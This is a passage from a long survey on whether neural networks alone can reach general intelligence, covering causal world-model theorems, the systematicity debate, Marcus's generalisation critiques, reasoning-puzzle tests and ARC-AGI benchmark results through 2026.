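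The theorem implies that a network that copes with a wide enough range of changes has learned about causes, even if its training looked like the curve fitting Pearl objects to. But it doesn't show that any training method will produce such a network. Richens and Everitt stress that if the causal model can't be worked out from the training data, the agent can't learn it and so can't be robust. Their proof also requires robustness to a very large set of changes and covers only decisions that don't themselves alter the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model. People are presumably agents of this kind, since they misjudge medicines and markets.

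A second theorem concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. Its success rate on each task is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

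√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and about 0.033 when n = 501. The observer gets this information by offering the agent choices between two goals. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, depending on which is more likely to succeed. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model.

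Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average. The error shrank as the agents mastered longer tasks. This weakens Brooks's view that an intelligent machine can use the world as its own model, because the behaviour of a machine that is good at long tasks contains an implicit model even if the machine has no explicit one.

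The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that the environment's rules never change, so it isn't a direct answer to Landgrebe and Smith. Richens and colleagues partly agree with them, concluding that training an agent for a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. But they apply this limit to every agent, "natural or artificial", and don't conclude that intelligence is impossible. Where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, they expect that an agent will have to learn while it acts, no faster than the world responds to its actions.

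## Whether thought needs symbols that networks lack

Richens and colleagues' theorem does not show what an agent's model of the world is made of. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thoughts are made of symbols, which combine by rules as words combine into sentences. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network, although a network might be the hardware that processes the symbols.

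### John and the girl

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
2. It is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbol systems explain it. If the first thought consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl in a certain arrangement, a mind that can have it already has all the parts of the second.
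4. A network either lacks such parts, and leaves the connection unexplained, or has them, and merely implements a symbol system.

To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English by memorizing a phrase book. This person might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals rarely do either. For example, they expect that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can usually also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

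The third step requires words to keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to the next. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who defended networks, doubted that they do. He thought a network would represent coffee differently depending on whether it had learned about coffee from cans or from trees. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Their example shows that some words need a stable meaning, but others could still vary.

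The argument is about how to explain human minds, and it doesn't imply any limit on what networks can do. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate this with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is some relation. A mind could store the sentences as a list and use them perfectly. But if every mind had all four, the list would not explain why no mind had only three. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbol system can also have gaps, for instance if one of its rules lets it represent only John as loving anyone. Because such a gap requires an extra rule, they claim only that symbol systems are systematic by default.

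The philosopher David Chalmers identified a flaw in the fourth step. Fodor and Pylyshyn examine networks with one unit for each concept, then assert that spreading a concept over many units changes nothing. In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), Chalmers points out that if this were right, no network could combine meanings, not even one that implements a symbol system. Yet everyone in the dispute agrees that such networks are possible. Chalmers allows that other readers take the argument to cover every system without symbolic parts, which would avoid the contradiction, but he thinks this version assumes what it should prove.

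### Smolensky's reply

A network with one unit for John, one for loving and one for the girl switches on the same three units for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so it cannot record who loves whom. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this by giving each person and each role a list of numbers and multiplying each person's list by the list for their role.

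For example, let John be (1, 1) and the girl (1, −1). Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each of John's numbers by each of the lover's gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The girl as beloved gives 0.8, −0.6, −0.8 and 0.6. The sums of these products are the activity of four units:

- John loves the girl: (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4)
- The girl loves John: (1.4, 0.2, 0.2, −1.4)

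To find the lover in the first thought, the network weights each pair of units by 0.6 and 0.8. The first pair gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1. The result is (1, 1), which represents John. No single unit represents John or the lover, yet the network can recover both people exactly. However, this method needs many units. With a hundred numbers per person and a hundred per role, the network would need 10,000 units.

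In *Systematicity redux*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin poses a dilemma for neural networks as a theory of the mind. He argues that a network that does not explain systematicity is inadequate, and that one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the language-of-thought theory. Smolensky's answer was that symbols can describe the information in such a network without describing how the network processes it. Chalmers supplied an example by training a network to turn the encoding of an active sentence directly into the encoding of the passive one, without first taking the sentence apart into words as a symbolic program would.

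The second half of the dilemma is not much of a problem for someone who wants to build AGI. If a network implements a symbol system and the result is generally intelligent, then a neural network is generally intelligent. Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no objection at all" to networks as implementations. But Smolensky warned that a network that only ran a symbolic program would be "just as brittle" as the program. Another question is how the symbols get into the network. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), the 1988 argument allows for a single network that combines concepts properly, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict its main point. Experiments can test whether training can do this.

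### A network that has seen only even numbers

Gary Marcus turned the argument into a prediction about training in a 1998 paper and in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. As he summarizes it in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, networks of various kinds generalize within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it.

His best-known example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers. It has four input units and four output units, one for each digit, and it trains only on even numbers, such as 0110 and 1010. It soon copies all of them, but when it is given 1111, it outputs 1110.

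The cause is how gradient descent updates weights. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input is 0 in every training example. If y is an output, t its target and x₄ the last input, the slope of the squared error for the weight from x₄ to y is 2(y − t)x₄. This is always 0 in training, so the weight keeps its random starting value. The last output unit also learns to give 0 whatever the other digits are. A hidden layer doesn't help, because the weights from the last input to the hidden units don't change either. Marcus argues that the network has learned separate facts about separate digits instead of a rule over a variable, such as "for any x, the output is x".

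Several changes remove the failure:

- The output units can share one weight and one constant, so that each computes wxᵢ + b from its own digit. The first three digits teach the network that w = 1 and b = 0, and the fourth digit then works as well.
- The network can receive the number as a single quantity instead of four digits. A unit that computes wx and trains on 2, 4 and 6 learns w = 1 and copies 7 correctly. Marcus pointed this out himself.
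- The training data can include odd numbers. For a network without hidden units, one is enough.

The test is also less fair than it looks. "Copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" fit the even numbers equally well, so nothing in the data favours the rule that people prefer. The network has the wrong inductive bias for the task, which is different from being unable to represent the right rule.

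Marcus could fairly reply that sharing a weight across positions builds in the variable that the original network lacked. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he cites LeCun's convolutional networks as proof that a little built-in structure makes learning more efficient. He also writes that a network could in principle learn to manipulate symbols, though he thinks it more likely that something has to be innate. He distinguishes systems with symbol manipulation built in, systems that can acquire it, and systems that can't. In 2022 he put current deep learning in the last group, with some caveats. His claim is therefore about the networks people have built. He would call a network that acquired the ability a hybrid, so it would not refute his general outlook.

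### From "jump" to "jump twice"

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni looked for the same weakness in larger networks. They made up SCAN, a language of about 21,000 commands that translate into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80 percent of the commands correctly translated up to 99.8 percent of the rest. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with every kind of command for the other verbs. The best network correctly translated 1.2 percent of commands such as "jump twice". When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8 percent.

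The networks did much better when "turn left" was the phrase that appeared only on its own, with a best score of 90.3 percent. This is probably because turning left is also part of "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks had been trained to combine that action with others. With "jump", they had in effect learned that it is never combined with other actions.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer but changed its training, giving it 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own made-up language. A puzzle includes up to 14 example phrases with their translations into coloured circles, then new phrases to translate. The word "dax" might mean a red circle in one puzzle and "repeat three times" in another, so memorizing its meaning doesn't help. The network has to work out the meaning from the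 examples and apply it to the new phrases, which is close to treating "dax" as a variable.

Twenty-five people gave the correct answer 80.7 percent of the time on a language that neither they nor the network had seen before. The network was correct 82.4 percent of the time when it chose answers at random in proportion to their probability, and every time when it gave its most probable answer. The 82.4 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained this network on answers that contained human-like mistakes at about the human rate. This caveat does not apply to the results on SCAN or on COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas.

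| Test | Errors with ordinary training | Errors with Lake and Baroni's method |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" seen only alone | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

For these tests, the researchers kept swapping the meanings of words during training. The network still failed completely on the longer sequences in SCAN and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

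Lake and Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas deny this, partly because the method doesn't explain why a systematic mind must be systematic, and partly because the network's behaviour is less systematic than it seemed. They gave the version with the best score 100 new phrases in the same test language and tested each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

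One phrase the network often got wrong has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "after" puts the second part first, so the answer is three blue circles followed by red, blue, red. In the original study, the network succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but the answer to that phrase is six blue circles, so a mistake in their order would not have shown. Accuracy on the new phrase also depended on colour. It was 62 percent when the colour that the examples showed only in isolation was green, and 16 percent when it was yellow.

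The network also struggled to learn rules for numbers missing from its training. In training, every rule produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating something five times, but not one for repeating it once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules that produced four circles, the networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training had included three and five.

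Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new phrases, and some would probably confuse people too. But it is hard to believe that anyone who had mastered three and five would misunderstand "four times". Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that their method doesn't extend to puzzles unlike those in training. Lake and Baroni's result shows that a standard network can learn to use a new word in new combinations, which the 1988 argument led many people to doubt. Marcus's boundary remains, but it now lies at unfamiliar kinds of rule rather than unfamiliar words.

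### Variables inside large language models

LLMs are not trained specifically on such puzzles, but their training text contains many passages that introduce a term and then use it. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 scored 58 percent on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023. Researchers have since studied the models' internal workings as well as their scores.

The most relevant study uses patterns from a 1999 experiment in which Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables such as "ga ti ga". The infants then listened differently to "wo fe wo", which has the same pattern in new syllables, and to "wo fe fe", which does not. The standard networks of the time could not extend the pattern to new syllables. In the 2025 study, Yukang Yang and colleagues gave language models, including a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, examples of the same two patterns in arbitrary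 tokens and traced how the models continued them. Early layers labeled each token as A or B according to its place in the pattern. Middle layers predicted whether A or B should come next, and late layers looked up which token A or B currently stood for. When the researchers copied the activity that encoded A or B from one example into another, the model's answer changed accordingly.

This looks very much like a rule over variables, and nobody built it in. It puts some LLMs, at least for some simple rules, in Marcus's middle group, the systems that can acquire symbol manipulation. It doesn't show that the models use such a mechanism whenever they should.

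Also in 2025, Florian Redhardt and colleagues trained ordinary networks on families of tasks assembled from a common set of parts. With more data and greater size, the networks began to solve combinations they had not seen, provided that the training combinations covered the possibilities well enough. In the networks that succeeded, a weighted sum of the internal activity was enough to identify the parts of each task. Fodor and Pylyshyn would want to know why the parts had to appear, but an engineer may only need them to appear when the data is varied enough. Real tasks, however, have far more possible parts than these experiments did.

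Newer language models can multiply longer numbers than older ones could, but they still struggle past a certain length. In 2022 Marcus noted that Minerva, Google's mathematical language model, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Early in 2025 Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, reported that OpenAI's o3-mini handled much longer numbers but struggled beyond about 13 digits. The long multiplication that children learn works for numbers of any length, though most children would make a mistake somewhere when multiplying 13-digit numbers.

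### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg to help and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 7 discs take 127 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. The other three involved swapping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

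Ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on easy versions. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but all the models failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although their limits allowed more. According to Marcus, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in fewer than 80 percent of its attempts with 7 discs and almost none with 8, and o3-mini was no better. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told him that giving the models the algorithm and asking them only to follow it didn't help.

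Alex Lawsen, a researcher, objected to the method in a reply that he wrote partly as a joke, with an AI model listed as co-author. He pointed out that the models' answers had a length limit, and that some models stopped early and wrote that the full list would be too long. He also noticed that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, so Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving them. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, the models wrote a correct one.

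The objection about the river is decisive for those puzzles, but the one about length is only partly right. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 13 discs takes about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000, but a solution for 8 discs takes only about 2,600. Occasional slips don't explain the failure at 8 discs either. If a model completes the 127 moves for 7 discs 70 percent of the time and is equally reliable at every move, it should complete the 255 moves for 8 discs about 49 percent of the time, but Claude's rate was close to zero.

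Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain repeated two of the tests in July 2025. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, and the models still got into trouble at around 8 discs. On river puzzles that have a solution, however, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. (These versions need a boat for at least four, which can carry any number of pairs by repeating one routine.)

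Later systems have done better at following a procedure. In September 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a complete plan, with all the facts they needed, and asked them to carry it out. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single answer. In November Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and asked it for one move at a time. An ordinary program collected several answers for each move until one was far enough ahead in the vote. The result shows that the model could apply a rule to positions it had almost certainly never seen. It is not evidence that the model could have planned the solution, because the researchers supplied the strategy. The evidence for single chatbots working unaided is mostly anecdotal, such as two comments under Marcus's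 article from readers who said their chatbots had managed 8 and 9 discs.

Marcus grants that many people would also fail with 8 discs, but he argues that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, so a system that fails this task doesn't qualify. The failure would matter much less under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which takes a well-educated adult as the standard.

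### From three families of models to all networks

Marcus reads Apple's paper as confirmation of what he has said about neural networks since 1998. But the reasoning models tested in the paper, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, are all LLMs. Their failure is evidence about other neural networks only if those networks share its cause.

Marcus thinks the cause is the limited range of the training data. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor example, because the web is full of explanations and programs for it. The models probably failed there because of the number of steps. The river puzzle fits his explanation better. Claude could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but not a river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has few examples of the latter.

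Other networks have also done well where these models did badly. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung described a network with about 5 million weights that improves its answer to a puzzle over several rounds. After training on variations of 1,000 sudokus, it solved 87 percent of a set of extremely hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, the same reasoning models that Apple tested, solved none. The new sudokus were of the same kind as those in training, so this doesn't contradict what Marcus says about unfamiliar data, but it shows that a small network can solve puzzles that leading LLMs can't. The network by He and Wu, which handled strings far longer than any in its training, is a more direct counterexample, although its memory was designed by hand.

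The wider claim has better support from experiments that didn't involve language, such as the tests of video generators at unfamiliar speeds. Together with the even numbers and SCAN, they make it reasonable to expect trouble whenever a network leaves the range of its training. They don't show that trouble is inevitable, since researchers have repeatedly removed particular failures by changing a network's design or training. But nobody has found one change that removes them all, and a generally intelligent machine could not depend on an engineer each time it met a new kind of problem. Marcus himself doesn't dismiss networks entirely. According to the same article, deep learning is not dead, and forms of it other than LLMs may eventually thrive, "especially those that play nicer with symbols".

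## Whether results belong to networks alone

Marcus would call a network that had learned to manipulate symbols a hybrid, but many engineers would call it a neural network. The claim that networks alone cannot reach general intelligence therefore depends on what counts as "alone". Many of the most impressive AI systems combine a network with something that follows explicit rules, in quite different ways.

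### From AlphaGo to a chain of thought

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, consisted of networks that guided a search program written by engineers. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, so no program can examine them all. AlphaGo's networks gave each move a probability and estimated who was winning. At each position, the search program looked further into the move with the highest value of

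Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate for the positions the move has led to so far, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is how many times the program has examined the current position, n is how many times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. If c is 1 and N is 100, a favourite move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and n = 80 scores 0.57. A neglected move with Q = 0.48, P = 0.1 and n = 3 scores 0.73, so the program tries that one next.

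Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, combines a neural network with a symbolic engine that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. The engine first produced the network's training data, 100 million theorems with proofs, by working out the consequences of random diagrams. On a new problem, the engine derives whatever it can, and if it gets stuck, the network suggests an addition to the diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the network might suggest the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner makes two triangles with matching sides, and the engine can then finish the proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, and the engine alone solved 14.

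The Program-Aided Language model (PAL), from 2022, is an LLM that solves word problems by writing programs for an ordinary interpreter to run. When its developers put much larger numbers into a set of school problems, PAL still solved about 61 percent, while the same LLM solved a little over 20 percent when it did the arithmetic in words.

An LLM that relies on a chain of thought, by contrast, uses nothing outside itself.

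### Three tests for a hybrid

To decide whether a system is a hybrid, it could help to ask who wrote the symbolic part, whether the network learned it, and whether the ability disappears without it.

| System | Who wrote the symbolic part? | Did the network learn it? | What remains without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Engineers | No | Play at about professional level |
| AlphaGeometry | Engineers | No, but the network learned from its output | No way to verify a proof |
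| LLM with Python | Engineers wrote Python, and the LLM writes each program | In part | Problems with small numbers |
| LLM that writes out its steps | The LLM, in notation that people invented | Yes | Problems that need few steps |

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, is a hybrid if the test is whether people wrote part of the program, but removing its search gives a less clear answer. DeepMind rated the complete program at 5,185 on the Elo scale and its network without search at 3,055. A 400-point gap on that scale means the stronger player should win about ten games for every loss, so a gap of 2,130 means about 200,000 wins for every loss. Yet 3,055 is close to the 3,144 rating of the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. Without search, the program is no longer superhuman but still plays like a professional. The answer also depends on whether the search is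 removed before or after training, because the network learned to play by imitating the search's choices.

The tests give even more conflicting results for an LLM that writes out its steps. No engineer wrote a symbolic component for it, but it would lose much of its ability if it had to answer without those steps. The removal test would therefore count it as a hybrid of a network and that network's own output, which is a strange result. The computer scientist Henry Kautz's list of hybrid types is broader still, since it includes networks whose inputs and outputs are symbols, and every LLM fits that description. Under such a broad definition, the claim that general intelligence needs a hybrid rules out almost nothing that the leading laboratories are building.

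The most useful test for the dispute about general intelligence seems to be who wrote the parts outside the network, because critics who say that networks need help are predicting that people will have to supply something training cannot. It also matters how specialized the handwritten parts are. AlphaGeometry's engine is useless outside geometry, whereas a Python interpreter is the same for every task and contains no solutions. An LLM that uses an interpreter still has to work out how to solve the problem, as an accountant with a calculator does.

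### The same systems in rival arguments

Marcus counts systems like these as support for hybrids. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he attributes the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in mathematics to two advantages of the subject. Symbolic tools can verify an answer, and developers can easily generate practice problems with answers that are certain to be correct. He argues that neither is possible for something like military strategy. This is a good reason to expect slower progress where nobody can check the answers. It is a weaker reason to call the finished model a hybrid, since symbolic tools that helped train a model need not be part of it when it answers questions.

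Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that programs relying on search and learning overtake those with human knowledge built in, which seems to support the opposite view. He wanted machines to make discoveries as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered. According to Scientific American, he told *Nature* in 2025 that the lesson still held and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

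AlphaGo fits both Marcus's and Sutton's arguments. Its search is symbolic, as Marcus wants, and search is one of the two general methods that Sutton recommends. The same is true of Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a network with a search through legal moves. Sutton objects to manual crafting, so his objection applies much more to AlphaGeometry's rules of geometry than to a search that could work in any game. The bitter lesson, like his objection to starting from human data, is a bet based on the field's history.

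People have built hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, although LeCun has said that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way networks learn. The usual reason given is that gradient descent needs a slope, which a statement that is either true or false doesn't provide. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to train the symbolic part itself by gradient descent. Logic tensor networks avoid it by giving statements truth values between 0 and 1. If A has the value 0.9 and B has 0.8, "A and B" can be given their product, 0.72, which rises smoothly as either value rises. In AlphaGo and AlphaGeometry, the networks learn from what the symbolic part produces, so no slope has to pass through it.

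The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling of MIT thinks the whole argument is a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she told *Nature*, meaning that she uses whatever makes her robots better. But she thinks the symbolic project Cyc was almost surely a bad idea. Cyc began in 1984 as an attempt to write down common sense as logical rules, and it now holds more than 25 million of them. Kaelbling's objection is that such rules have too many exceptions.

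Jiayuan Mao, who studied with Kaelbling, has some of the best evidence that combining networks with symbolic programs reduces the data they need. Her system answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program then finds the rubber one, finds the green one and compares their positions. Mao says that a network on its own needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, a hundredth as many, her system still reaches 92 percent. A similar system did far better than a network-based one at guiding a robot when it encountered unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea.

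However, the network alone did reach 99 percent, so Mao's result concerns the efficiency of learning, not what networks can learn. Some of the gain in efficiency also came from people, who decided in advance that questions about these pictures break down into steps such as finding and comparing. The same gain would be more surprising on questions that nobody had analysed beforehand.

### Chollet's case for program search

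Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles so that each one needs a rule the solver has not practised. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each puzzle has two to six pairs of grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells and in up to ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the coloured shapes might fall to the bottom of the grid. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the matching one.

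Chollet's argument that deep learning is not enough for such puzzles has three premises:

- A trained network is a smooth function, and it handles new cases by interpolating between the examples it has seen.
- A new puzzle may need a combination of steps that does not lie between any known examples.
- Finding such a combination takes a search through possible programs.

In 2023 he compared an LLM to a database of millions of small programs, and a prompt to a search query. Willison quotes him calling this database "continuous and interpolative", meaning that a slightly different prompt retrieves a slightly different program. This works well for writing styles, since a poem can be halfway between the styles of two poets. But a program that sorts numbers in ascending order may differ by a single symbol from one that sorts them in descending order, and no useful program lies halfway between them.

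Searching blindly through programs is impractical too. With 100 basic operations, there are 10¹⁰ possible programs of five steps and 10¹² of six. Chollet therefore wants to use a neural network to select which programs to try, much as AlphaGo uses one to select which moves to explore.

The first premise is the weakest. It fits a network that answers in a single pass better than one that writes out a guess, finds that the guess fails on the second pair of grids, and tries another. That process is also a search, but the network learned it rather than being programmed to do it.

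For years the scores supported Chollet's view, rising only from zero for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He guessed at the time that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, using a second model to judge them. If so, o3 resembled hybrids such as AlphaGo, but if it only wrote one long chain, it was a network working through its own steps. OpenAI has not published enough to settle this, so outsiders can't use o3's score to decide between networks and hybrids.

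The score counts against the claim that no system built on an LLM can solve unfamiliar puzzles. It does not count against the claim about scaling, because earlier models had grown enormously without much progress on ARC-AGI. Chollet still held the view about scaling a year later, writing in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025): "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization".

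### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, requires solvers to combine several rules. GPT-4.5 scored zero and o3 reached 1 or 2 percent, according to The Decoder, while people averaged about 60 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition for programs that run cheaply and offline scored 24 percent. The best commercial models had reached 40 to 50 percent by December.

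Chollet explained the commercial gains as "preemptive brute forcing". He told Fast Company, as quoted by wjfox and funkervogt in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, that he believed OpenAI had spent tens of millions of dollars training for ARC-AGI-2 on puzzles generated from the public samples. This would make the gains consistent with his first premise, because with enough practice puzzles, even a new one lies between familiar examples. But he was estimating what a private company did. His explanation also makes the argument harder to refute, since a critic can explain any high score this way unless the test is unlike anything the developers could prepare for.

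ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, was an attempt at such a test. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People with no preparation solved all 135 of them, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. The score on each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions, a program that needs 15 gets 44 percent and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Every leading model scored below 1 percent in March.

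The scores soon rose. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with later figures from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The Standard column shows results when every company's models use the same basic software, and the last column shows the best result listed.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, best listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
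| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The cheap offline programs also improved. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and that four teams passed 85 percent. His article is a secondhand account of ARC Prize's announcement.

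### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two official scores for Astra, 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

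OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Without those settings, it had to work out the game again at every move. Memory also mattered more than how long Astra reasoned about each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent under the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning under the Standard harness.

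Neither harness makes Astra a hybrid in an interesting sense, because neither contains rules about the games. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, however, much of the solution came from the people who wrote the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a harness built by hand for that game, and zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet's criterion is nearly the same as the authorship test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer.

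Even 62.7 percent may be better than most people would do, since OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The comparison is rough because Astra's score comes from different games. ARC Prize counted actions and found that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer than the median person on 96 percent of levels. This counts in Astra's favour under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but outsiders don't know how much earlier practice with similar games it had.

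Astra's notes are the most interesting evidence about symbols. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, and said that the key question is how robust this ability is. The notes support his view that symbols help in thinking about a new situation. But Sutton could reply that nobody crafted those symbols by hand, which counts against the view that people have to build them in.

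When ARC Prize let Astra run code in another harness, it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked these predictions against what happened. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which entered a smaller model that also writes code in the 2026 competition, found that hand-crafted tools made results worse. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. These results are close to what the bitter lesson predicts, although the model still relied on an interpreter that people wrote.

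### Small networks that never learned a language

Several networks have solved ARC-AGI puzzles without training on text, so their results are evidence about neural networks beyond LLMs. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has two connected parts, one of which updates more slowly than the other, and it improves its answer over several rounds. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau developed at Samsung, also improves its answer over several rounds but has only a single, smaller part.

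| Network | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (2025), tested by ARC Prize | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
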